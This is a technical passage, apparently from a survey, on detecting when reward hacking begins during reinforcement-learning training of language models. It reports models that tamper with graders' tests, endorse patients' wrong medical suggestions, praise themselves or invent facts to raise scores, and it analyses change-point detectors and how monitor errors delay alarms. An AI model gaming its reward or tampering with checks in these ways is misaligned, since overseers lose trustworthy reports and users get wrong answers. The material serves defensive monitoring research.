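| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
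| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

No hacking appeared with the friendly closing on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those settings for the model to find them in the time available. That is plausible, but chance is hard to rule out with one run per setting, given how much it affected take-off in the puzzle games described earlier.

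The width of the interval shows how much the choice of threshold matters. In the HealthBench run with planted words, prevalence rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111, so any reasonable threshold gives nearly the same onset. In the fixed-layout run, prevalence reached 20% at step 171 but did not reach 30% until step 311, and the candidate onsets span 142 steps. The detection agent's largest error, 82 steps, came from this run, but its answer lay inside the interval, so whether it was a bad miss or an acceptable answer depends on which reference the evaluator uses.

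In five of the six runs, the reference onset is the earliest candidate, and in the sixth it is one step later. The intervals therefore lie almost entirely after the reference onset. A detector will look slower when scored against the reference onset alone than when scored against the interval.

Five of the researchers checked whether people can identify the shortcuts reliably. They drew 120 answers from four of the runs, taking ten from before the onset, ten from around it and ten from after it in each run. Each rater saw the answers in random order, without the training step or the reward, and marked the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant. All five agreed on 85 of the 120 answers, and on all but one of the rest they differed only between neighbouring labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.897. This is good evidence that the labels are repeatable,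 but weaker evidence for the exact onset steps, because raters can agree about each answer without agreeing on how many such answers make an onset.

### Why some hacks begin earlier

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. They call an answer good if its clean score exceeds 0.5. They measure the association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

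Under the proposed mechanism, if a feature tends to appear in good answers, training that rewards those answers also makes the feature more common, and the policy soon receives the bonus often enough to learn it. If the feature appears mostly in poor answers, ordinary learning pushes its frequency down. The leakage term in Moya and colleagues' equation describes a similar effect.

Within each dataset, runs with lower odds ratios always had later onsets. But each dataset has only three runs, and random ordering would produce this pattern in both datasets one time in 36. The pattern also depends heavily on self-praise, which had by far the lowest odds ratios and the latest onsets.

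The researchers also varied the size of the bonus for two of the settings, the fixed layout on VerInstruct and the planted words on HealthBench. They write that the setting with the higher odds ratio had the earlier onset at every bonus size, but their figures do not support this. At a bonus of 0.3, the layout had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79) but the later onset (step 316 against step 133). The same was true at a bonus of 1.0, where the layout's odds ratio was 0.95 against 0.87 and its onset came at step 262 against step 70. Only the original bonus of 0.5 gave the predicted order, and that order reversed when the researchers calculated the odds ratios from the first 30 steps.

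Some other property of the layout must have delayed its onset, possibly its difficulty. When the researchers asked the untrained model directly for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of 300 trials, the self-praise in 95% and the planted words every time. Wang and colleagues use this difference to explain why the layout spread slowly after its onset, but it could also have delayed the onset itself. The planted words reached 20% prevalence sooner with a larger bonus, at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, step 93 with 0.5 and step 80 with 1.0. The layout reached 20% at about step 170 with every bonus.

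### Hacks that exist before training

A threshold works poorly when the policy hacks from the start. The planted word "whisper" was already in most stories when training began, so there is no onset to detect under a 50% rule.

Wong and colleagues designed a more realistic medical task. Each patient's question ends with a suggestion, which is wrong half the time. An answer receives a reward of 1 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 if it is incorrect but agrees with the patient. The hack is to endorse a wrong suggestion. The model sometimes did this before training, so the researchers compared hack rates before and after training instead of counting the runs in which hacking began.

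In this task, a threshold can also be too high to cross reliably. Only half the prompts contain a wrong suggestion, so a model that agreed with every patient would have a hack rate of about 50%. Whether it crossed a 50% threshold would then depend on how many prompts in the batch happened to contain a wrong suggestion. Measuring the rate only on those prompts raises the maximum to 100%. When the suggestion is right, the answer alone doesn't show whether agreement reflects medical knowledge or flattery.

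When a hack exists at the start of training, engineers can define onset as a specified rise above its initial rate. On an S-curve with $g = 0.22$, the odds of hacking double in about three steps whatever the starting rate. Engineers would still need enough rollouts to measure the change, and a batch of 256 is too small to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### Failed attempts and correct answers that tamper

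The count of hacks also depends on how each rollout is labeled. A program may replace the grader's tests and still fail because its code doesn't pass the replacement tests. Another may solve the exercise and also replace the tests.

Deng and colleagues count both kinds as hacks if the replacement tests are harmful, meaning that they accept an empty placeholder, reject a known correct solution or check less than the real tests do. Wong and colleagues label each kind separately and reserve "reward hacking" for programs that pass their own tests but fail the real ones. Beigi and colleagues use only the scores and define a hack as scoring at least 0.8 on the proxy and less than 0.1 on the complete tests, which excludes both kinds.

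Suppose that in a batch of 256 rollouts, 90 programs pass only their own tests, 20 tamper and fail, and 25 tamper although their solutions are correct. The hack rate is 53% on the broad count, which includes all three groups, and 35% on the narrow count, which includes only the first. Only the broad count passes a 50% threshold, but with steady growth of 0.22 per step, the two counts are only about three steps apart.

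The gap between onset dates can be much larger when a first wave of tampering attempts fails and a second wave succeeds, as in the experiments by Wu and Tang. A broad count with a low threshold would put the onset in the first wave, while a count of successful hacks would put it in the second.

The narrow count leaves out failed attempts at tampering, so it matches what training reinforces more closely, since those attempts earn no reward for passing. But correct answers that also tamper earn full reward, so the update makes tampering more likely along with the correct solution, and the model can later use tampering to pass with a program that doesn't work. An early-warning system has good reason to track these answers separately, as Wong and colleagues do, even if they don't count towards the onset.

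Partly correct programs pose a similar problem. In the environment where Deng and colleagues displayed example tests in the prompt, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every displayed example and fails every hidden test. This keeps honest programs that miss a few cases from being labeled as hacks. However, a program that lists the displayed answers and returns 0 for everything else also avoids the label if 0 is the right answer to even one hidden test. Where such lucky passes are common, the measured onset will be late.

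### When researchers disagree about what is a hack

In a third task from Wong and colleagues, the model writes a short biography of a historical figure. The reward combines the number of facts, the proportion that are true and the overall quality of the writing. During training, the model learned to raise its total score by adding many facts at the expense of accuracy. The researchers call this reward hacking because the results are far from what they intended.

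Arguably, the model is making the trade the formula rewards. It hasn't bypassed any test, and some readers may find a biography with twenty facts, two of them wrong, more useful than one with five correct facts. The case for calling it a hack rests on what the designers wanted, which the score doesn't record. Even someone who accepts the designers' judgement needs a second threshold, for how much of a biography must be invented to make it a hack, before computing a hack rate. Changing that threshold can move the onset as much as raising the hack rate that counts as onset from 2% to 50%.

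Researchers also disagree about whether an exploit counts as a hack only if the model recognises that it has failed the task. Beigi and colleagues examined the model's written reasoning about a fixed set of exploits at different points in training. At step 40, the model described the exploit as a correct solution in 82% of cases and acknowledged that it was wrong in 11%. By step 200, those figures were 14% and 74%. Counting only acknowledged exploits would therefore give a later onset. For monitoring a run, it makes more sense to count them all, because an exploit earns the same reward whether or not the model acknowledges that it is wrong.

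## Detection delay against false alarms

Statisticians have worked out in detail how soon a detector can report a change in an idealised case, where observations are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. Suppose that 0.5% of rollouts are hacks before the change and 2% after it, that each step has 256 independent rollouts, and that a monitor labels every rollout correctly. Each step then contains an average of 1.28 hacks before the change and 5.12 after it. All figures for this example are calculated from these assumptions. In a real run, the monitor makes mistakes and the baseline can move, so delays will usually be longer.

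### The evidence in one batch

The basic measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data if the change has happened divided by their probability if it has not. A classical theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other way of judging a single observation misses fewer changes for the same risk of a false alarm. Detectors usually work with the logarithm, because evidence from independent observations then adds up. For a batch with $k$ hacks, the log-likelihood ratio is

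$$\ell(k) = k\ln\frac{0.02}{0.005} + (256-k)\ln\frac{0.98}{0.995} \approx 1.40\,k - 3.89.$$

Each hack adds about 1.39, and each honest rollout subtracts about 0.015. A batch is evidence of a change if it contains three or more hacks, and evidence against one otherwise.

The average of $\ell$ is −2.1 per step before the change and +3.3 after it. The second figure is the information per step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For one rollout it is

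$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.005} + 0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.995} \approx 0.0128,$$

and 256 independent rollouts provide 256 times as much, or 3.29. The unit is the nat, which is what information comes out in when the logarithms are natural ones.

### Combining the batches

A Shewhart chart in its modern form raises an alarm at the first step where $\ell$ exceeds a threshold. In this example, the rule amounts to a limit, such as seven, on the number of hacks in one batch.

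In symbols, CUSUM's running total of the evidence is

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell_n\bigr), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The total equals the largest sum of evidence over any series of consecutive batches ending at the current step. In effect, the detector tries every possible change point and keeps the one that best fits the data.

CUSUM is closely related to a test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to decide between two hypotheses. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the test. It adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total leaves a fixed band, then accepts one hypothesis or the other. CUSUM repeats this test with the lower edge of the band at zero, starting again each time the test ends in favour of "no change".

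The Shiryaev–Roberts detector adds up the evidence for all possible change points instead of keeping only the best. It works with the likelihood ratio itself, $e^{\ell}$:

$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,e^{\ell_n}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

The 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that the change has only just happened.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) needs no likelihoods:

$$Z_n = \lambda X_n + (1-\lambda)Z_{n-1}.$$

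$X_n$ can be any measurement, such as the number of hacks. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the latest batch has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the batch ten steps before the latest about 2%. The average is easy to compute and doesn't require a model of hacking, but its alarm threshold depends on how the measurement behaves in a clean run.

The table shows all these quantities for four batches with one, two, five and six hacks. The EWMA starts from the clean average of 1.28.

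| Hacks in batch | Log-likelihood ratio | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.49 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.22 |
| 2 | −1.09 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 31 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 4.52 | 7.64 | 2,930 | 2.88 |

A Shewhart chart with a limit of 7 raises no alarm on these batches. A CUSUM with a threshold of 5 raises one at the fourth batch, because a count of 5 followed by a count of 6 is much stronger evidence of a change than either count alone.

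### Measuring false alarms and delay

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of steps before a detector raises an alarm when no change occurs. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. A CUSUM whose threshold is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, has an average run length of at least 1,000 steps.

The same guarantee is easy to derive for Shiryaev–Roberts. In a clean run, the likelihood ratio of a new batch has a mean of exactly 1, so $R_n$ grows by 1 per step on average. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) show in *Quickest Change Detection* that the average run length therefore equals the average value of $R_n$ at the alarm, which is at least the threshold. A threshold of 1,000 thus guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000.

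Delay is harder to summarise because it depends on when the change happens and on the detector's state at that moment. A CUSUM total that is at 3 when hacking begins will reach its threshold sooner than one at zero. Statisticians use three main criteria for measuring delay.

Lorden's criterion, from 1971, takes the mean delay for the worst possible change point and the worst possible record before it. For CUSUM, the worst record is one that leaves the total at zero. Moshe Pollak's less pessimistic version, from 1985, still takes the worst change point but averages over the earlier records that have not caused an alarm. Albert Shiryaev's criterion, from the early 1960s, treats the change point as random. In the standard version, if the change has not yet happened, it has the same probability $\rho$ of happening at each step. The best detector minimises mean delay while keeping the probability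 of an alarm before the change below a set limit.

For both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, the worst case under Lorden's and Pollak's criteria is a change at the first step. Engineers can therefore measure worst-case delay by simulating runs with reward hacking from the start.

### Which detectors are optimal

CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion. Lorden proved that its delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rarer, and George Moustakides showed in 1986 that, at every false-alarm rate, no detector with the same average run length does better. The Shewhart chart is optimal for a narrower goal, maximising the probability of an alarm at the step where the change occurs.

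The exact solution to Shiryaev's problem is also known: update the probability that the change has already happened, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. With a threshold of 99%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. As $\rho$ shrinks towards zero, a rescaled version of this detector becomes Shiryaev–Roberts. To a first approximation, the prior adds $|\ln(1-\rho)|$ nats to the information from each batch. If hacking has a 1% chance of starting at each step, the prior adds 0.01 nats, which is negligible beside the 3.29 from the batch itself. The prior matters more when the batches are small or the change is slight.

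Pollak's problem had no exact solution for four decades. Earlier work found detectors whose gap from the optimum shrinks to zero as the average run length grows. Two of these are versions of Shiryaev–Roberts that start from a carefully chosen or random value instead of zero. Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solved the general problem for independent observations and any finite average run length. The proof fixes a limit on the delay, finds the longest average run length that any detector can achieve within that limit, and then finds the smallest limit that allows the required run length. Fixing the limit turns the search into a linear optimisation problem, although an infinite one.

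Detectors that can be made arbitrarily close to optimal update a statistic much like Shiryaev–Roberts, but the constant 1 in the update and the alarm threshold can both vary over time. The improvement can be large in small examples. When the probability of a positive observation doubles from 25% to 50% and the average run length is 2, the best delay is 1.5 observations, compared with 2 for the best member of the Shiryaev–Roberts family. For normally distributed data with an average run length of 10, the best-tuned Shiryaev–Roberts detector was at most about 2% slower than Tajer's numerical benchmark. The exact formula for yes-or-no data covers average run lengths only up to $1/p$ observations, where $p$ is the rate of positives before the change. At a rate of 0.5%, that is 200 rollouts, less than one batch. For monitoring a training run, the new result mostly confirms that the older detectors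 can't be improved much.

### The cost of fewer false alarms

When the average run length is long, the smallest achievable mean delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{\text{information per step}}.$$

Lorden and later Tze Leung Lai proved that no detector can do better than this to first order, and CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both achieve it. The limit exists because $n$ steps of hacking typically produce a record with a likelihood ratio of about $e^{nI}$, where $I$ is the information per step, so the record is only about $e^{nI}$ times rarer in a clean run. One step here gives a factor of 27, and a detector that reacts to such records will often react to clean runs too. Two steps give a factor of about 700, and three give about 19,000.

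For an average run length of 1,000 steps, the formula gives a delay of $6.91/3.29$, or about 2.1 steps. The delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds only 0.7 steps.

The example is small enough to check by working through the possible sequences of counts. The delays in the next table count from the first changed batch, which is step 1.

| Detector | Alarm rule | Average run length | Mean delay |
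|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 6 or more hacks | 500 | 2.5 |
| Shewhart | 7 or more hacks | 2,900 | 3.9 |
| Shewhart | 8 or more hacks | 18,700 | 6.9 |
| CUSUM | total of 5.0 | 1,100 | 2.4 |
| CUSUM | total of 6.9 | 7,000 | 2.9 |

The CUSUM with an average run length of about 1,100 takes 2.4 steps to detect the onset, close to the predicted 2.1. The difference arises partly because evidence arrives in whole batches, so the total usually jumps past the threshold. These jumps also make the guaranteed threshold of 6.9 very conservative. It guarantees an average run length of 1,000, but the actual figure is about 7,000.

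The Shewhart chart does reasonably well here because a fourfold rise is easy to see in a batch of 256. To match the CUSUM's run length of 1,100, it would also have to alarm on about a third of the batches with exactly six hacks, and its mean delay would be 3.3 steps. For a jump to 10%, both detectors would almost always alarm on the first changed batch. For a rise from 0.5% to only 1%, the chart with a limit of seven would take about 65 steps, while the formula gives about 16 steps for a detector that accumulates evidence and has the same run length.

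Detection delay depends strongly on the size of the change. Doubling the hack rate provides about 0.5 nats of information per step, less than a sixth of what quadrupling it provides.

The formula can mislead when the information per step is very small. In the simulation by Xie and colleagues, where the mean of a normal distribution shifts by 0.1, each observation provides 0.005 nats. For an average run length of 1,000, the formula gives a delay of nearly 1,400 observations, while a standard continuous-time approximation for CUSUM gives about 240. The formula is proved for very large run lengths, and 1,000 is too short when each nat takes 200 observations to gather.

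Even a more refined formula is accurate only when false alarms are rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee tested one for Shiryaev's detector on a shift of 1. When the chance of a false alarm was 12%, the formula predicted a mean delay of 10.3 observations, but the simulated mean was 6.9. When the chance was about six in a million, it predicted 30.2 and the simulated mean was 27.6.

Individual delays also vary widely around the mean. Xie and colleagues' detector detected the shift of 0.1 after 60 observations. Shiryaev's detector took about 500 in Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulation of the same shift. Each figure comes from one simulated record, so they are weak evidence of which detector is faster.

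### False alarms in a run of limited length

An average run length of 1,000 steps sounds safe for a run of 400 steps, but it leaves a substantial risk. In a clean run, the waiting time before a CUSUM's first false alarm is roughly exponential, so the chance of an alarm within 400 steps is about

$$1 - e^{-400/1000} \approx 0.33.$$

About one healthy run in three would trigger an investigation or a halt. Reducing that to one in twenty requires an average run length of about 7,800 steps before a false alarm. The CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 has a false alarm chance of about 6% per healthy run, and its mean delay is only half a step longer than with a threshold of 5. When each batch is this informative, there is little reason to accept frequent false alarms. How high to set the threshold depends on how much harm a late alarm and an unnecessary halt would do.

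The conversion from average run length to probability doesn't work for every detector. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, point out that a detector could raise no alarms for 1,000 steps and then raise false alarms almost constantly. Its average run length would exceed 1,000, but a false alarm would almost certainly interrupt any longer training run. They prefer to limit the probability of a false alarm in the next $m$ steps, given that none has occurred so far. If that probability never exceeds $\alpha$, the average run length is at least $1 + m(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. A long average run length does not, in general, guarantee that this probability is low, although it approximately does for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts.

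They also question the use of mean delay when the change may be temporary or a late alarm is useless, and recommend maximising the probability of detection within a fixed window instead. This criterion would suit a brief wave of failed tampering like the one Wu and Tang observed. In the example above, the CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 detects the change within three steps 71% of the time. The Shewhart chart with a limit of seven does so 59% of the time, even though it raises false alarms more than twice as often.

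Running many charts multiplies the false alarms. Engineers might keep one for each type of exploit, each programming topic and each internal measurement. If they run a hundred charts, each with an average run length of 1,000 steps, they will get a false alarm about every ten steps. When the charts share data, the alarms tend to cluster, but there are just as many of them.

Raising every threshold offsets the extra false alarms from running a hundred charts, and it adds little delay if each chart still uses all 256 rollouts. For one false alarm per 1,000 steps across the whole set, each chart needs an average run length of about 100,000 steps, which raises the first-order delay from 2.1 steps to 3.5. Dividing the rollouts among the charts adds much more delay. A chart for one of a hundred equally common programming topics receives between two and three rollouts per step, so detecting the same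 rise from 0.5% to 2% within that topic would take hundreds of steps. Narrow charts are worthwhile mainly when hacking is likely to be concentrated in one topic, raising the rate there much further than the overall rate.

### Rollouts from the same prompt

The calculations so far treat all 256 rollouts as independent. In practice, a batch might contain sixteen rollouts for each of sixteen prompts, and hacking is more likely on some prompts than others, so hacks occur in clusters.

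If one prompt in a hundred leads the policy to hack half the time and the other prompts never do, the overall hack rate is still 0.5% and the average batch still contains 1.28 hacks. But about 15% of batches include at least one of the risky prompts, and those batches typically contain eight hacks or more. The Shewhart chart with a limit of seven would raise a false alarm about every nine steps instead of every 2,900. A CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would raise false alarms at least as often, because a single batch with seven hacks would push it over the threshold.

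Milder correlation also hurts detection. Under a standard formula from survey sampling, the variance of the batch average grows by a factor of $1 + 15r$ when each prompt has sixteen rollouts and any two of them have a correlation of $r$. A correlation of 0.1 makes the factor 2.5, so the batch is worth about 100 independent rollouts. Even with a threshold adjusted for the larger variance, the delay would rise from about two steps to about five.

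The simplest remedy is to treat each prompt as one observation, for example by counting the prompts with at least one hack. Another is to set the threshold by resampling clean data in blocks. Greenberg describes a bootstrap method for the related problem of detecting when a trained agent's rewards fall because its environment has changed. Rewards within an episode are correlated but episodes are independent, so the method resamples whole episodes from a record of normal operation. It then finds the threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm within a chosen number of episodes below a set limit, including for several tests run in parallel. In a simulated running task, various detectors tuned this way raised a false alarm in about 5% of clean trials, each 50 episodes long.

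Resampling whole prompts would handle clusters in the same way. But unlike Greenberg's fixed agent, a policy in training changes at every step, so older clean data gradually become unrepresentative of the policy's normal behaviour.

Greenberg also found that the average reward can be a poor summary of correlated data. Rewards at points in an episode where they are noisier or largely repeat one another should get less weight. The method computes the weights from the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how much each reward varies and how strongly each pair moves together. These weights are optimal for normally distributed rewards that all fall by the same amount. Similar weights could reduce the influence of prompts with erratic hack rates on a chart.

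Successive batches also depend on one another, because the hacks in one batch affect the policy that generates the next. Lai's version of CUSUM handles many such cases by replacing each likelihood with the likelihood given all earlier observations. If the average evidence per step after the change settles at some value $I$, the smallest possible delay is again about the logarithm of the average run length divided by $I$. A spreading hack does not meet this condition, because the evidence per step keeps growing.

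### An unknown and growing hack rate

Engineers rarely know in advance what hack rate to expect after onset. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 2% has an average increment of about $359q - 3.89$ when the true hack rate is $q$, which is negative when $q$ is below about 1.08%. If the rate rises from 0.5% to 1% and stays there, the CUSUM keeps falling back to zero and raises an alarm only after an unusual run of batches.

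A growing rate eventually passes that point. On an S-curve that starts at 0.5% with a growth rate of 0.225, the hack rate passes 1.08% after about 3.5 steps and 2% after about six. Without random variation, the CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would raise its alarm at about the sixth step, whereas it would take 2.4 steps after a sudden jump to 2%.

One solution is to estimate the new rate from the data. The generalised likelihood-ratio detector considers every possible change point and, for each one, the hack rate that fits the later batches best. For yes-or-no labels, the best-fitting rate since step $k$ is just the observed share of hacks $\hat p_k$. The statistic becomes

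$$\max_{k \le n}\; 256\,(n-k+1)\,D(\hat p_k \,\|\, 0.005),$$

where $D$ is the information per rollout and the maximum includes only stretches with a share above 0.5%. Applied to the last two batches of the earlier table, with eleven hacks in 512 rollouts, it gives 7.67. The CUSUM designed for a rate of 2% gave 7.64, because the true share was close to 2%. If the rate had risen to 1% or 20% instead, the advantage would be larger.

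Chance patterns in a clean run can also match one of the many possible rates, so the more flexible detector needs a higher threshold for the same average run length. It also has no simple step-by-step update, which Xie and colleagues call a major drawback. To save computation, statisticians often consider only change points within a recent window. For one series in a 400-step run, the full search takes about 80,000 simple evaluations, which is trivial compared with the computation needed to train a language model. Computation becomes a concern only with thousands of series or more complicated statistics.

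A mixture detector averages the likelihood ratio over possible rates instead of choosing the best one, weighting each rate by its plausibility. With almost any weights, the detector achieves the best possible delay to first order as false alarms become rare. A compromise that takes less computation is to run a few CUSUMs side by side, designed for rates such as 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%, and raise an alarm when any of them crosses a common threshold. This is a generalised likelihood-ratio detector restricted to four rates, and each CUSUM's running total keeps its simple update.

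Both approaches can also use a growth curve in place of a constant rate. The unknowns are then the starting step and the growth rate, and the detector finds the S-curve that best fits the recent batches. Evidence should accumulate faster than with a constant-rate detector when hacking follows the assumed curve, but hacking in real runs can stall, decline or level off.

### Guarantees without a probability model

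All these detectors need a probability model for clean data, and a wrong model can make the stated average run length meaningless, as with the clustered prompts. Nonparametric detectors have guarantees that hold for a broad class of distributions.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, build detectors from confidence sequences, which generalise the ordinary confidence interval. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each step, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability, so an engineer can check it after every batch without inflating the error rate. Their simplest detector raises an alarm when two of the intervals no longer overlap. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, however long the run. But its delay grows with the length of the clean period, roughly as the square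 root when that period is long, because the old data dilute the new.

Their main detector adds a second sequence of intervals, which it builds backwards from the latest observation. At each step, the first sequence uses the data from the start of the run onwards, and the second uses the last observation, the last two, the last three and so on. The detector raises an alarm when the two sequences are inconsistent with each other. If each sequence has an error probability of $\alpha$, the average run length is at least $1/(2\alpha) - 3/2$, so setting $\alpha$ to 1 in 2,000 guarantees an average of just under 1,000 steps. Apart from logarithmic terms, the bound on the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the change.

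This detector works without an estimate of the hack rate before or after the change. One version requires only that each observation lie between 0 and 1, so the observation can be the fraction of a prompt's rollouts that are hacks. This gives one observation per prompt, so correlation between rollouts of the same prompt no longer matters.

The detector's generality makes it slower. In one simulation by Shekhar and Ramdas, the mean of a normal distribution shifted by 0.4 at observation 800, and the alarm came 464 observations later. For a detector that knew both means, the first-order formula gives a delay of about 86 observations at an average run length of 1,000. The comparison is loose because the two detectors may have different false-alarm rates and the 464 comes from one trial. When the earlier mean is unknown, the detector also needs enough data from before the change to estimate it.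 If hacking begins within the first few training steps, the detector has little earlier data for comparison unless engineers sample the policy extensively before training.

E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2022, take a different approach that resembles betting. They combine scores called e-processes, each of which starts at 1 and has an expected value of at most 1 for as long as nothing changes, whichever of the permitted distributions is the true one. A simple e-detector for the hack rate follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with a bet in place of the likelihood ratio:

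$$M_n = (1 + M_{n-1})\bigl(1 + \lambda(x_n - 0.005)\bigr).$$

Here $x_n$ is the share of hacks in the batch, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which can be at most 200. As long as the expected share is at most 0.5%, the second factor has a mean of at most 1. $M_n$ then grows by at most 1 per step on average, so raising an alarm when it reaches 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 steps. This holds even if hacks cluster within a batch, because the argument depends only on the expected share.

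With $\lambda = 150$, the bet multiplies the score by 0.25 after a batch with no hacks and by 3.25 when 2% of the batch are hacks. If the rollouts are independent and the hack rate is 2%, the logarithm of the score grows by about 1.08 per step. The delay is then about six steps, compared with two for a detector that assumes independence. The four extra steps seem worth accepting for a guarantee that holds under any pattern of correlation within a batch. However, the method requires a firm upper limit on the clean hack rate, which the backward confidence sequences do not.

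A trained classifier can also supply the bets. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, train one on stored examples of normal and abnormal data, then bet on the labels it assigns to new data. They build a change detector from this test. The classifier can make many mistakes, as long as it gives each kind of data the correct label more often than any other label. Early reward hacking would violate this condition if each rollout were a separate observation. When only 2% of rollouts are hacks, even a perfect classifier labels 98% of rollouts normal, so "normal" remains the most common label after the change. The classifier would have to classify whole batches and be trained on some in which hacks are still rare.

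## Signals of hacking that is already under way

Once hacking has begun, a detector needs a measurement that rises with the share of rollouts that are hacks. Engineers can compare the proxy reward with a stricter check, count the rollouts that a monitor flags, alter responses to find out what the scorer rewards, or measure the model's internal activations. All of these methods produce errors, and even a small rate of false flags delays an alarm considerably.

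### The price of imperfect labels

In the earlier example, the hack rate rose from 0.5% to 2% in batches of 256 rollouts, and every label was correct. Suppose instead that the monitor catches 80% of hacks but also flags 5% of honest rollouts. At a hack rate of $h$, the share of rollouts it flags is

$$0.8\,h + 0.05\,(1-h) = 0.05 + 0.75\,h.$$

The flagged share then rises only from 5.4% to 6.5%, or from about 14 flags per batch to 17. Chance alone moves the count by three or four flags from one batch to the next, so the change is hard to notice.

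The table shows the effect of different error rates, calculated for this example. The delays come from the first-order formula, with an average run length of 1,000 steps.

| Honest rollouts flagged | Hacks caught | Flagged share, before and after | Information per step (nats) | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.5%, 2.0% | 3.29 | 2.1 |
| 0% | 80% | 0.4%, 1.6% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.3%, 1.1% | 1.3 | 5.3 |
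| 1% | 80% | 1.4%, 2.6% | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 100% | 5.5%, 6.9% | 0.47 | 15 |
| 5% | 80% | 5.4%, 6.5% | 0.30 | 23 |

If the monitor catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts, information falls to about 0.3 nats per step and the delay grows about elevenfold, to 23 steps. False positives cause nearly all of the added delay. Missing a fifth of the hacks adds only half a step if there are no false positives, whereas flagging 5% of honest rollouts adds 13 steps even if the monitor catches every hack. When hacks are rare, a monitor that catches half of them but almost never flags honest rollouts is better than one that catches 80% and flags 1% of honest rollouts.

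The formula overestimates the delay when each step provides so little information. A standard refinement for CUSUM gives a mean delay of about 16 steps for the last row. A CUSUM with perfect labels and a similar average run length took 2.4 steps, so the true increase in delay from imperfect labels is closer to sevenfold.

The penalty for using the poor monitor is even smaller if the hack is spreading, because false flags matter less as real hacks begin to outnumber them. On the S-curve that starts at 0.5% and grows at 0.225 per step, a CUSUM with perfect labels would raise an alarm at about the sixth step, after about 18 hacks. With the poor monitor, it would raise one at about the eleventh step, when the hack rate is between 5% and 6% and the policy has produced nearly 70 hacks.

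Engineers can avoid most of the added delay by sending each flagged rollout to a slower and more reliable check. If that check removes every false flag, the detector moves from the last row of the table to the second, where the delay is 2.6 steps. This requires about 15 extra checks per step. By the same formula, applying the check to 16 randomly drawn rollouts would give a delay of about 34 steps.

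The calculation also assumes that the monitor's error rates stay fixed. If the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 6.1% while the hack rate stayed at 0.5%, the flagged share would reach the same 6.5%, and the detector would raise an alarm even though hacking had not increased.

### Comparing the proxy with a stricter check

The stricter check might be a larger set of hidden tests for programs, or a more capable judge or a human expert for essays and medical answers. Checking every rollout this way is usually too expensive, so engineers have to choose which ones to check.

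Training reinforces a hack only if the proxy accepts it, so it makes sense to sample only from accepted rollouts. If the proxy accepts 40% of rollouts, including all the hacks, then a rise in hacks from 0.5% to 2% of all rollouts is a rise from 1.25% to 5% of accepted ones. Checking 32 accepted rollouts per step gives a first-order detection delay of about seven steps, compared with 17 for 32 rollouts drawn from the whole batch.

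The two scores also disagree when a genuine attempt at the task passes a weak set of tests but fails a thorough one because it mishandles an unusual input. If this happened to 5% of the genuine attempts in the sample, the delay would rise from seven steps to about 23. Reading the programs that fail, to separate these mistakes from exploits, would remove most of this delay.

When the scorer is a language model, its disagreements with other judges can reveal specific weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using judges (which they call verifiers) to decide whether an answer met each item on a list of criteria. Training against weak judges produced large gains in proxy reward that did not carry over to stricter reference judges, and the exploitation grew during training.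 It was concentrated in a few recurring errors, in which the weak judges gave full credit for meeting part of a compound criterion, treated implied claims as stated, or accepted material only loosely on topic.

Stronger judges substantially reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it. In some cases the problem was the criteria, because even strong judges using the list of criteria preferred answers that judges without it rated worse. A gap between two judges cannot reveal this problem if both use the same list. Engineers would need a check that does not use the list, at least on a small sample.

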